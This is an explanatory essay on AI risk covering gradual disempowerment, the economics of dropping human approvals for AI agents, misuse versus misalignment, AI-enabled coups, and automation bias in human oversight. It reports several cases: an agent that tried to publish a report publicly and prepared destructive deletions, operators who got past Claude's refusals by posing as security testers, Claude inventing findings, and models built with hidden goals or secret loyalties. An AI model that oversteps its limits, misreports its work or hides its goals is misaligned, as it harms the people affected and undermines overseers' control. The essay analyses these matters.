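*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human labour. A government that relies on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep many of them reasonably content. If AI systems take over the work, that dependence weakens even if nobody wants it to. The effects can also reinforce one another. Companies that need few workers can use their wealth to influence the law, and a government that draws its revenue from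 those companies has less reason to resist. The paper concludes that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, without a sudden jump in AI ability or any AI system that sets out to take power.

One objection is that people would still own the companies, and pensioners and shareholders already have income and political influence without working. But ownership lasts only as long as courts and governments enforce it, and those institutions might also stop serving people. Another objection is that AI systems that truly served their users would warn them what was happening and help them respond. This would help people who had not noticed the trend, but it would help the factory owners less, because an honest adviser would tell each of them that the lake was dying and that dumping was still profitable.

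A small group of people could also keep control of the institutions while everyone else lost influence. That would be a grave harm, but a different one from the disempowerment of all humanity. The argument also depends on how completely AI replaces human work and on whether people act while they still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues mostly explain how disempowerment could happen and give little basis for predicting either.

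Gradual disempowerment could end in the outcome Carlsmith fears, with people unable to recover control, but it would require different remedies. In his argument, developers could prevent the catastrophe by building systems whose objectives never lead them to seek power in unintended ways. The factory systems don't seek power and already have the objectives their owners gave them. To stop the dumping, the owners would need a charge of more than 2 units on each factory that dumps and someone with the authority to collect it.

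## Does competition push separate AI services into one autonomous agent?

Companies that use several AI services have to decide how closely to join them. Suppose an insurer handles storm damage claims with four services. One reads the customer's photographs, another checks the policy, a third estimates repair costs and a fourth looks for fraud. An employee then approves the payment.

The insurer could merge these services into one model, one product or one chain of authority. To merge the models, it would replace all four with a general model that does every job. To merge the products, it would buy everything from one supplier, although that supplier's product might still contain four models. To merge the authority, it would let the system that assesses a claim also pay it without anyone else's approval. Any of these mergers can happen without the others. For example, the insurer could use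 one model and still require a manager's signature for every payment, or it could let four models from four companies pay claims without a signature.

Drexler's case for safety depends most on keeping authority divided.

### The case for agents

The usual alternative to an agent is Karnofsky's tool AI, which gives advice and leaves the decision to people. The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete such tools for two reasons.

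One pressure toward autonomous agents is that people want results more than advice. A driver wants to arrive, and an investor wants the profit from a price difference that lasts a few microseconds. Human approval takes time, which limits what a firm can gain by improving everything else. If approval takes up half the time needed to make a trade, improving the trading software can't make the whole process more than twice as fast, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. A firm might therefore replace the person with software that is faster or cheaper, even if it is worse in many other respects.

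Gwern illustrates this with "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, and people now mainly prepare openings. But chess is unusually easy to automate, because every game has a clear result and a program can practise as often as its owner likes. An insurer, by contrast, may not learn for months whether it was right to reject a claim.

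His second reason is that agency also helps with thinking. A system can learn more from the same effort if it chooses which examples to study, how long to work on a question and what to look up. Similarly, medical researchers who check results as they arrive can often end a trial sooner than if they had fixed its size in advance. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, and became better than any human only after playing against itself and meeting positions that no human record contained.

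Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also leaves out the effort of making an agent, and he concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing to train.

The second reason supports a narrower conclusion than the first. A system that decides which pages to read before it estimates a repair uses agency, but it does not need the power to pay anybody. Some critics also think that most of a system's intelligence will come from large models trained to predict fixed data, and that developers can add a small amount of agency on top. That described the language models of 2023 well, but it fits less well now that developers train models by reinforcement learning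 on long tasks.

A tool can become more like an agent while people still make every choice, as YouTube's recommendation system did. The old system predicted which video a viewer would watch next. Engineers replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning to take account of later effects. Gwern cites a talk in which the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said the system could lead users "toward a different state". Viewers still clicked on each video, but the system now chose suggestions partly for their effect on what viewers did afterwards.

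Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect people to build systems that plan with strategic awareness. The main one is that such systems are useful, and his example of an automated chief executive shows that they don't have to be a single model. He also notes that people can do some of the work in a modular system, including oversight, but he expects pressure to automate more of it as machines get faster and human involvement slows them down more.

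His second reason is that a planner may be the cheapest thing to build, even for jobs that don't require one. He compares this to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable, so customers end up with flammable tables although nobody wanted them to be flammable. For most jobs, developers lack the data to train a separate system, so they may prefer to train one system with a broad picture of the world and adapt it. Developers of language models have largely done this, so text services have already gone far toward merging into one model.

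Training a system very hard to predict text could also produce planning inside it that nobody intended. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that engineers cannot keep AI systems docile just by wishing to, because systems trained to be more effective tend to become more driven. But even a driven model can make payments only if somebody gives it access to the accounts.

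### Ten approvals or one

The pressure to remove human approvals grows as machines improve. Suppose a complicated insurance claim goes through ten stages, each with 2 minutes of machine time followed by a 30-minute wait for somebody to approve the result. The claim takes 10 × (2 + 30) = 320 minutes. If the insurer keeps only the last approval, it takes 10 × 2 + 30 = 50 minutes. The table shows what happens when the machines get faster.

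| Machine time per stage | Total with ten approvals | Total with one approval | Gain from dropping nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 320 minutes | 50 minutes | 6.4 times as fast |
| 1 minute | 310 minutes | 40 minutes | 7.75 times as fast |
| Almost none | 300 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 times as fast |

Doubling the machines' speed saves ten minutes whether there are ten approvals or one, which is 3 per cent of the total time with ten and 20 per cent with one. An insurer that pays for faster models will therefore get little benefit until it removes approvals, even if the approvals are as valuable as before.

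The calculation overstates the pressure when delays don't matter. Staff and machines can work on other claims while one waits for a signature, and a homeowner may not care whether a payment takes one hour or five, although a trading firm cares a great deal about such delays. But the insurer also has to pay its staff. If each approval takes half an hour of somebody's work, a thousand claims require 5,000 hours with ten approvals each, compared with 500 hours with one approval each.

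The calculation does not depend on the number of models. Ten models from ten suppliers could do the ten stages in either arrangement, so delay is a reason to merge authority but not to merge models.

### Why services might stay separate

Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents offer "no compelling value" because buyers pay for particular services, such as a settled claim or a spacecraft design, and no single service needs every ability. Keeping the parts separate also lets developers test each part, reuse the reliable ones and compare rival proposals.

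But an agent that settles storm claims from start to finish has a bounded task, so it could count as a service under his definition. His argument therefore gives the insurer no strong reason to keep using four models or requiring a human signature.

Drexler separates three roles for people, which differ in whether they slow the work. People can participate in a process, which may delay it. They can also guide it by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it and step in when something looks wrong, and neither of these need slow it down. He made this argument only about basic AI research, such as the search for better training methods, and expressly excluded applications that act directly on the world. The insurer's payments are such an application. A manager who watches payments and can halt them adds no delay, but some bad payments will go out before the manager reacts.

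In other work, approval is part of what the customer is paying for. Drexler points out that a designer has to find out what people want, so consulting them is part of designing. In medical research, laws and institutional rules require human oversight of experiments on living subjects, so a laboratory would have to break the rules to gain an advantage by skipping oversight.

Tomašev and colleagues make an economic case against merging the models. A leading general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. The group expects this to produce many specialized models, with software called a router sending each request to a suitable one. They think specialized models might still be slightly cheaper even if the price of leading models fell sharply.

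Using a specialist model may save too little to cover the cost of the router that decides which model gets each task. Suppose a general model costs 10p per claim and a specialist costs 1p but can handle only 80 per cent of claims. Sending the rest to the general model gives an average of 0.8 × 1p + 0.2 × 10p = 2.8p, which saves 7.2p per claim. If the general model's price falls to 2p, the average falls to 1.2p and the saving is only 0.8p. A router that costs 1p per claim to run and maintain would then cost more than it saves.

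Specialists have other disadvantages. In the earlier experiments, agents lost information when they passed work to one another and used part of their budget on messages. Bostrom, whom Gwern quotes, thought it infeasible to write special software for every job in a modern economy, since many jobs would change before the programmers had finished. General models reduce this difficulty because a developer can create a fraud checker by writing instructions for an existing model. The insurer could then keep four separate roles while running only one model.

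The law can push in either direction. Tomašev and colleagues mention the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many agents contribute to a result. An insurer might respond by buying from a single supplier that it can hold to account. It might also keep requiring a human signature so that it can show a court that somebody took care. Gwern says regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always remain.

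### When a merger pays

Economists use transaction costs, such as the cost of finding suppliers and checking their work, to explain why companies do some jobs themselves and buy others in. A similar rule applies to AI services. A merger is worthwhile if

H > S + A,

where H is the saving on handovers, S is the value of the specialisation that the merger destroys, and A is the added expected cost of accidents. The terms mean different things for each kind of merger.

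| What the insurer merges | Saving on handovers | Lost specialisation | Added risk of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Less information lost between stages | Cheap models that are good at one job | One blind spot affects every stage |
| Products | Less work connecting suppliers' software | Freedom to pick the best supplier for each job | One supplier's fault stops everything |
| Authority | Shorter delays and lower wages | An experienced assessor's judgement | Nobody can refuse a bad payment |

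A merger can also make accidents less likely. If the repair estimates are often wrong because the software that reads photographs leaves out hidden damage, a single model that has access to all the information might make fewer mistakes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that dropping the signature on payments would save the insurer £12 per claim in wages and delays. It would lose £4 per claim to overpayments that an experienced assessor would have caught. Without the signature, one more claim in 10,000 would lead to an accident in which the system sends customers' bank details to criminals. Each accident would cost the insurer £30,000 and its customers £170,000.

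Accidents are then expected to cost the insurer £3 per claim and the customers £17. Keeping the signature costs £12, while dropping it costs the insurer £4 + £3 = £7, so the insurer drops it. If the insurer had to count everybody's losses, dropping the signature would cost £4 + £20 = £24, and the insurer would keep it. Dropping it saves the insurer £5 per claim but leaves everybody together £12 worse off, much as the factory owners profited from dumping waste in a lake they shared.

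A court could change the decision by making the insurer compensate its customers. In this example, the signature becomes worth keeping once each accident costs the insurer more than £80,000 in total. But compensation works badly for the largest harms, because a firm with £50 million in assets cannot pay for £5 billion of damage and has little reason to plan for the difference. Some losses do fall on the firm, as in 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost it more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm could trade profitably at such speeds with many people in the process.

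Firms may also underestimate the risk in good faith. If the new arrangement caused one extra accident per 10,000 claims, an insurer that tried it on 1,000 claims would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no extra accident. But the savings would appear in the first month's accounts, and the insurer could use them to undercut a more careful competitor.

### What companies have merged so far

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22 per cent.

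Most of this use is confined to a few departments. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports from the same survey that 12 per cent of all respondents were scaling agents in information technology, 11 per cent in knowledge management, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing. The survey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps autonomously. Their use shows that firms want more than advice, as Gwern predicted, but a system can meet this definition whether it consists of one model or ten, and whether or not somebody approves its work.

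Evidence about products is mixed. In the same survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Those organisations use fewer outside suppliers, but they may end up with more specialised programs than before. A general agent that writes a custom program to track roof repairs is close to Drexler's idea of a service that develops other services. Tinkoff and colleagues also found that the firms reporting the largest financial benefits from AI were scaling a wider range of AI tools than other firms, so agents do not seem to have replaced all the other tools.

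Cost affects firms' use of AI partly as Tomašev and colleagues expect. About 20 per cent of survey respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui of McKinsey says the price per token has fallen but firms' token use has risen even faster, especially in software development and complex reasoning, which benefit most from leading models. Most firms still plan to spend more. They have a reason to send easy work to cheaper models, but the survey figures do not show how many do.

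Some well-known products combine models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasoned for longer. Anthropic's research product used one Claude model to direct copies of a cheaper one. Customers see one product in both cases, and each company supplied all the models in its product. These two examples show that a single product can use several models, but not how common this is.

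The clearest change has been in how much authority agents have to act on their own, at least in programming. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, describes one alternative, a sandbox that isolates the agent from anything it could damage. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new ability, and a less restricted agent avoids this handover work.

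Many users removed some approval steps themselves. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped approvals. On 14 August, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

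Among the team and enterprise customers who adopted this mode, its users completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Anthropic sells the product, and more productive programmers may have been more likely to switch, so the mode may have caused only part of the difference. Two customers work in a way that closely matches the example with ten approvals. Agents at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, work overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. Engineers at Adobe also receive finished pull requests. People at both companies now approve the result instead of each step.

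Users seem to keep more control over plans than over single actions. They approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests to act, but rejected 39 per cent of its plans. This fits Drexler's expectation that people would hand over quick tactical decisions and keep strategic ones. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises an Anthropic study, describes a similar change, with experienced users moving from taking part in the work to monitoring it. They approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, and the longest sessions ran for over forty minutes without a pause.

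The automated check also complicates the idea that competition produces a single agent. For most decisions, Anthropic replaced a person with another software component that can block the agent's proposed actions. The system therefore has more parts but needs less human approval. This doesn't establish whether the check protects people as well as a human reviewer would, or whether it misses the same dangers as the agent.

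Organisations with more to lose have been slower to adopt the new mode. Anthropic at first kept it optional for large enterprises and for customers who reached Claude through cloud companies, so that their administrators had time to review it, but planned to make it the default for them too. In late October, Anthropic said it would extend the mode to most Claude apps on individual and team plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

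Mistakes have so far led Anthropic to add narrower limits instead of restoring approval for every action. When used internally, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. In another session, it prepared deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of chips. The automated check stopped both. Anthropic has since described rules that never allow the agent to send code or secrets to outsiders in this mode, however the user phrases the request. The product also returns to human approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

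OpenAI imposed a much broader limit after the Hugging Face attack by cutting off access to the main research model, but it lost no sales because it had never planned to release the model.

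## If a person supplies the goal, is the danger misuse or misalignment?

The insurer chose the objective of its claims system, and most AI systems likewise get their objectives from the people who run them, some of whom want to do harm. Writers on AI risk usually distinguish misuse, in which a person intends the harm, from misalignment, in which the harm comes from an objective that nobody meant the AI system to have. It is misuse if a man tells an AI system to empty his neighbour's bank account and it does, but misalignment if he tells it to build up his savings and it empties the neighbour's account on its own initiative.

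Misuse and misalignment have different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, groups risks by what would reduce them. To reduce the risk of misuse, the company tests whether a model could cause severe harm and, if it could, adds security and restricts how people can use it. For misalignment, the company starts by improving people's ability to oversee the system.

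It is hard to classify a danger as misuse or misalignment when a person and an AI system each supply part of the capability bundle. Suppose an army officer wants to rule his country, and an AI system works out how he could do it and carries out most of the plan. The officer supplies the persistent objective, without which the system would not have sought power. He could not have made the plan himself, and relies on the system for planning, strategic awareness and skill.

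Carlsmith's argument covers only unintended power-seeking, so it leaves out this case, in which the officer intended all of the power-seeking and remains in charge. He describes his subject as one specific worry among many and does not imply that the officer's plan is safe.

His reason for singling out power-seeking applies to the officer's system too. A power-seeking agent works against the people who oppose it, whereas a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown causes damage that people can clear up without active resistance. A system helping the officer would also work against the people who opposed it. For everyone else in the country, the result could be as bad as if the system had thought of the plan itself.

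### Four cases

A landlord who runs a block of flats with an AI system could cause harm in at least four ways.

| Case | Example | Whose objective explains the harm | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful goal, faithfully carried out | He wants the older tenants gone, so the system schedules drilling outside their bedrooms until they leave | The landlord's | A supplier that cuts him off, a system that declines such requests, or the threat of prosecution |
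| A harmless goal, pursued by harmful steps | He asks for less unpaid rent, and the system sends tenants forged court orders | The system's version of his goal | Better training, limits on what the system can send, and somebody who reads its letters |
| A goal that continues after its author has dropped it | He orders evictions before a demolition, then cancels the demolition but forgets the instruction | One the landlord used to have | Instructions that expire unless a named person renews them |
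| Several instructions that combine badly | The accountant has the system turn off the heating in flats where nobody has moved for two days. The security manager has it change the locks on unheated flats. A tenant returns from hospital in January and cannot get in | Nobody's | Somebody responsible for checking how the instructions interact |

A remedy for misalignment can make misuse worse. Training the system to follow the landlord's wishes more closely might prevent the forged court orders but also help him drive out the older tenants, much as Yum warned about language agents. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned general AI agents would pose catastrophic risks, but that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It also argues that, in principle, alignment need not have this effect. A system might,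 for example, learn to serve its user only within limits that protect other people. The paper recommends technical safeguards and, especially, good governance to reduce the remaining risk.

The July 2026 agents belong in the second row. OpenAI did not intend their attack on Hugging Face, but it had switched off the usual safeguards and failed to keep the agents isolated. The landlord might bear similar responsibility if he knew that his system had threatened tenants before and kept using it because the rent came in.

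Such negligence doesn't fit neatly into a division between accidents and misuse. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took the essay to mean that negligent but unintended events could account for much, perhaps most, of the existential risk from AI. Rohin Shah replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

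In the third row, the system can begin as an instrument of misuse and become misaligned when its owner changes his mind. The landlord wanted the evictions on Monday but not on Tuesday, although the system did the same thing on both days. If it stops once somebody deletes the instruction, the main fault is his forgetfulness. But if it hides the instruction or locks him out to keep the evictions going, it is seeking power in a way he did not intend, and Carlsmith's argument applies.

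In the last row, neither instruction is harmful alone, and the system follows both correctly. Asking whose goal caused the harm does not help the tenant, but someone who read the two instructions together could have foreseen it.

### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, classify risks by whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, it is a malicious person, whose motives or access others might change. For an accident, it is usually an engineer, who could have been more careful or competent. They call a third kind structural risk, where changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same because the situation pushes everybody towards the same choice.

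Suppose landlords who drive out older tenants earn more than their competitors and buy up their competitors' buildings. Persuading one landlord to behave better would not protect his tenants for long, because he would probably have to sell to someone less scrupulous. A law that bound every landlord would protect tenants better.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the historical example of European railways before the First World War. The railways' interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which some historians think helped cause the war. Nobody misused the railways, and they ran as their designers intended. AI could have a similar effect if it helped countries find one another's hidden nuclear missiles. A government that feared losing its missiles might attack first in a crisis, even if it had no aggressive aims.

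Competitive pressure can also contribute to what looks like an accident. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing their unit.

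Structural risk includes harm that nobody directs, such as antibiotic resistance caused by thousands of pharmacy systems that each follow their instructions. But the Uber crash shows that the category overlaps with misuse and misalignment, and most serious accidents and crimes probably have some structural cause. The label is more useful for finding additional remedies than for classifying an event. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and describes structural risks as a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach.

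### From ChaosGPT to GTG-1002

People have been giving AI agents harmful goals since the first agents became available. In April 2023, an anonymous user set up an AutoGPT agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity and establish global dominance. It searched the web for information on powerful nuclear weapons, posted threats on Twitter, and tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused. ChaosGPT had a persistent harmful goal but lacked the skill to make any progress towards it.

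Two years later, hackers with a more practical goal had much better models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

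The operators chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and what data to take. Copies of Claude did most of the work between these decisions, directed by software that divided the attack into small tasks and tracked progress. Stored notes let the operators resume a campaign days later or hand it to another operator.

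Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep. These figures measure effort, but the operators made most of the decisions about the campaign's purpose in their few minutes of work.

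Claude's training would normally have led it to refuse, but the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they gave it tasks that each looked harmless on its own. The campaign was misuse by any ordinary definition, but Claude, which supplied most of the skill, lacked the information to recognise it. A model that reliably declines harmful requests offers limited protection if the person making them can hide the harm. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led to the attack's detection.

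Claude also overstated its findings to the operators often and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. They had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A more honest model would have been more useful to the operators, which is a small example of the tension Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

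Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the account, which named no victims and included none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to check the story or look for the same intruders. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Others doubted that attackers could get so much more out of Claude than honest users could, and pointed to the low success rate and the reliance on standard hacking tools. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it recommended AI for defence in the same report. It inferred the AI's share of the work, 80 to 90 per cent, from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and outsiders cannot check that estimate. The criticisms weaken the estimate more than they weaken the general description of who did what.

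Later cases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that state services, criminals, political activists and lone individuals have all adopted this way of working. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one operation, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it if they had. People mainly refined the agents' written instructions.

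Anthropic also examined 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI systems rather than in technical skill. A person who has a harmful goal and can coordinate agents may therefore be able to get the missing expertise from a model.

### Seizing power without many people

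GTG-1002 needed only a few operators, but someone who wants to rule a country has traditionally needed many more people to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this requirement. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. If AI systems did these jobs, a leader could make them loyal to one person. Soldiers might refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but military robots would obey it unless their developers had designed them to refuse. The leader might not need to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

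Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two further dangers. Someone who controls AI development could give the systems a secret loyalty, which each generation would build into the next. Researchers have built models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves, so that nobody else had comparable advice, weapons or means of detecting a plot.

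In one story that illustrates these dangers, the head of an American government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has those systems make all later ones secretly loyal to him. The army tests the new systems, finds nothing wrong and installs them in its drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, the head of the project orders robots to surround the White House, without ever having to persuade another person to join him.

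*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why such a regime might last. Strikes and uprisings lose their power when the economy and the army no longer need people. AI systems could also keep enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator dies. The dictator's goal would then be like the landlord's forgotten eviction order, except that nobody would be able to delete it.

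There are several reasons to doubt that this would happen. Armies should be wary of autonomous weapons, since the weapons could be used first against the government that bought them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect some caution, but think military competition could lead governments to rush. They think the danger is greatest if one project is far ahead of the others or if armies deploy fully autonomous systems, so it should be smaller where several developers have similar abilities and can inspect one another's work. 80,000 Hours also notes that anyone who took over one government would still be far from controlling the world's future.

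Other critics accept that a coup is possible but question whether preventing one should be a priority. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. One commenter pointed out that a human takeover would then be an improvement if it ruled out an AI takeover that was otherwise more than 10 per cent likely. If the chance was 20 per cent, for example, the coup would destroy 10 per cent of the value but prevent an expected loss of 20 per cent.

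A reply in the same discussion challenged the assumption that the two risks are independent. The leader of a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power and has few human allies to watch them. If the systems then hand power to the leader, alignment has probably worked quite well, and an AI takeover was less likely than it seemed. If its chance was only 5 per cent, the coup lost 10 per cent of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 5 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is also disputed, because the report's announcement suggests that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover.

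Concentrated power could have other benefits. A single developer would not have to cut corners on safety to beat competitors, and fewer people would have access to dangerous technology. 80,000 Hours answers that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same risks, and that a struggle for sole control might make everyone more reckless. It also accepts that efforts to prevent a coup could backfire. For instance, stricter government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but might make it easier for an official.

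Many of the proposed precautions help with both kinds of takeover. An audit for hidden objectives could find one that a chief executive had planted or one that had arisen in training. The two kinds could also be hard to tell apart in practice. One participant in the discussion imagined AI systems that let a human leader believe he was in charge because this was convenient for international politics. The systems were almost certain to displace him later. In that case, the officer's coup would look like misuse to him and to the public, although the systems' own objectives explained the outcome.

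### Are people easier to stop?

Some people find it reassuring when a human supplies the goal, because people fear prison, listen to arguments, lose elections and grow old, whereas an AI system with a faulty objective may not be limited in any of these ways. They are right when others can find the person responsible, that person has something to lose, and the system stops when the person does. The landlord meets all three conditions, because his tenants know who he is, a court can fine him, and he can change the system's instructions in a minute.

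Courts in the countries GTG-1002 attacked have little power over its operators, because the operators' own government sponsors them. Anthropic stopped the activity it could see by banning accounts over about ten days, which cut off the operators' access but didn't change their goals. Bans can't stop people who run a capable model on their own computers instead of depending on a company's servers.

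Delegation weakens deterrence partly by making culprits harder to identify. Investigators used to infer that a state or a large criminal group was behind a sophisticated attack, but Anthropic reports that this inference is no longer reliable. Delegation also gives more people the ability to attack, so there are more people to deter. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would attempt a catastrophic attack in a given year if able to. If 100 people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them tries is about 1 per cent. If AI gives 50,000 people the ability, the chance is more than 99 per cent, even though the proportion of people who would try is unchanged.

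Persuasion and replacement are also less useful once the work is under way. An operator who approves an attack and regrets it an hour later may find that the system has already copied the data. Removing a leader does not delete the instructions that other systems have stored, and a successor may choose to keep them. In the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the leader would also have less reason to listen to anybody, because he would no longer need anything from the people who might object.

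A harmful goal is in some respects harder to stop when it comes from a person. A company can shut down or retrain an AI system without a trial, and the system starts with no money, citizenship or political supporters of its own. An officer has all three, and he can order other people to leave the system running. Even if someone persuades him to give up his plan, he still has to tell the system to stop, and it has to obey.

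## Do the people in an AI pipeline act as a check on it?

Many AI systems depend on people to approve their proposals or do work the systems cannot do. Any of these people might stop a harmful plan, whether its goal came from a person or from a fault in training. They might also approve the plan without noticing the harm, or supply the one ability the systems lacked to carry it out.

Suppose a water company uses an AI system to decide how much chlorine to add to the supply, and an engineer has to approve each change. Her approval protects customers only if she has what she needs to catch and reject a bad change.

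| What the engineer needs | How the check can fail |
|---|---|
| Sight of the relevant facts | Her screen shows the proposed dose but not the sensor readings behind it |
| Time | Two hundred changes arrive in one shift |
| Competence | She has never set a dose herself and cannot recognise a wrong one |
| Authority to stop the work | The change goes ahead after ten minutes unless a director objects |
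| No strong reason to approve | Her bonus shrinks with every change she delays |

An expert reviewer with plenty of time will still approve adding a dangerous dose to the water if she never sees the reading that would reveal the danger. Missing that one piece of information can make her approval worthless. The company could then replace her with a program that always answers yes, and the water would be no less safe. Carlsmith applies the same standard to people in modular systems, such as a manager who approves every plan.

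Tomašev and colleagues apply a similar standard to their patchwork AGI. They concede that including people arguably makes the idea trivial, since a network of agents could easily seem general if a capable human did the hard parts. For them, whether a network that includes people counts as a patchwork AGI depends on how much those people decide. If the network sets its own objectives and gives people only narrow jobs, it is still a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". For example, a chemist who tests one sample for such a network adds to its abilities but doesn't control it.

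### Trusting the machine too much

Psychologists call people's tendency to defer to an automated system and examine less for themselves automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Linda Skitka and colleagues produced both kinds in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored their instruments less well than participants without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments showed otherwise.

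Many governments nevertheless rely on human oversight to make automated decisions acceptable. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can comply by adding a person who approves everything. Others let officials override the machine, and still others require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

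Green concludes from the research that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. London police who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from the advice of software that estimates whether defendants are safe to release, they often did so to detain someone, and they were often harsher when the defendant was Black. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. Automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

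However, Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by software that helps them decide which families to investigate. Most of the research he reviews also concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Officials cannot quickly test these predictions the way a programmer can test code by running it.

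Some of the policy guidance Green reviewed treats frequent disagreement with the machine as a sign of genuine oversight. He objects that if officials often have to overrule an algorithm, the agency should fix it or stop using it. The approval rate is also weak evidence by itself. The Claude Code users who approved 97 per cent of the agent's actions were careless if many of those actions were harmful, but not if nearly all were routine. Judging whether they acted as a check would require knowing how many of the harmful actions they refused.

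### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Much of the evidence about people who supervise language-model agents comes from software companies, because they keep records of who reviewed what. Traditionally, a colleague reads each pull request before it is merged.

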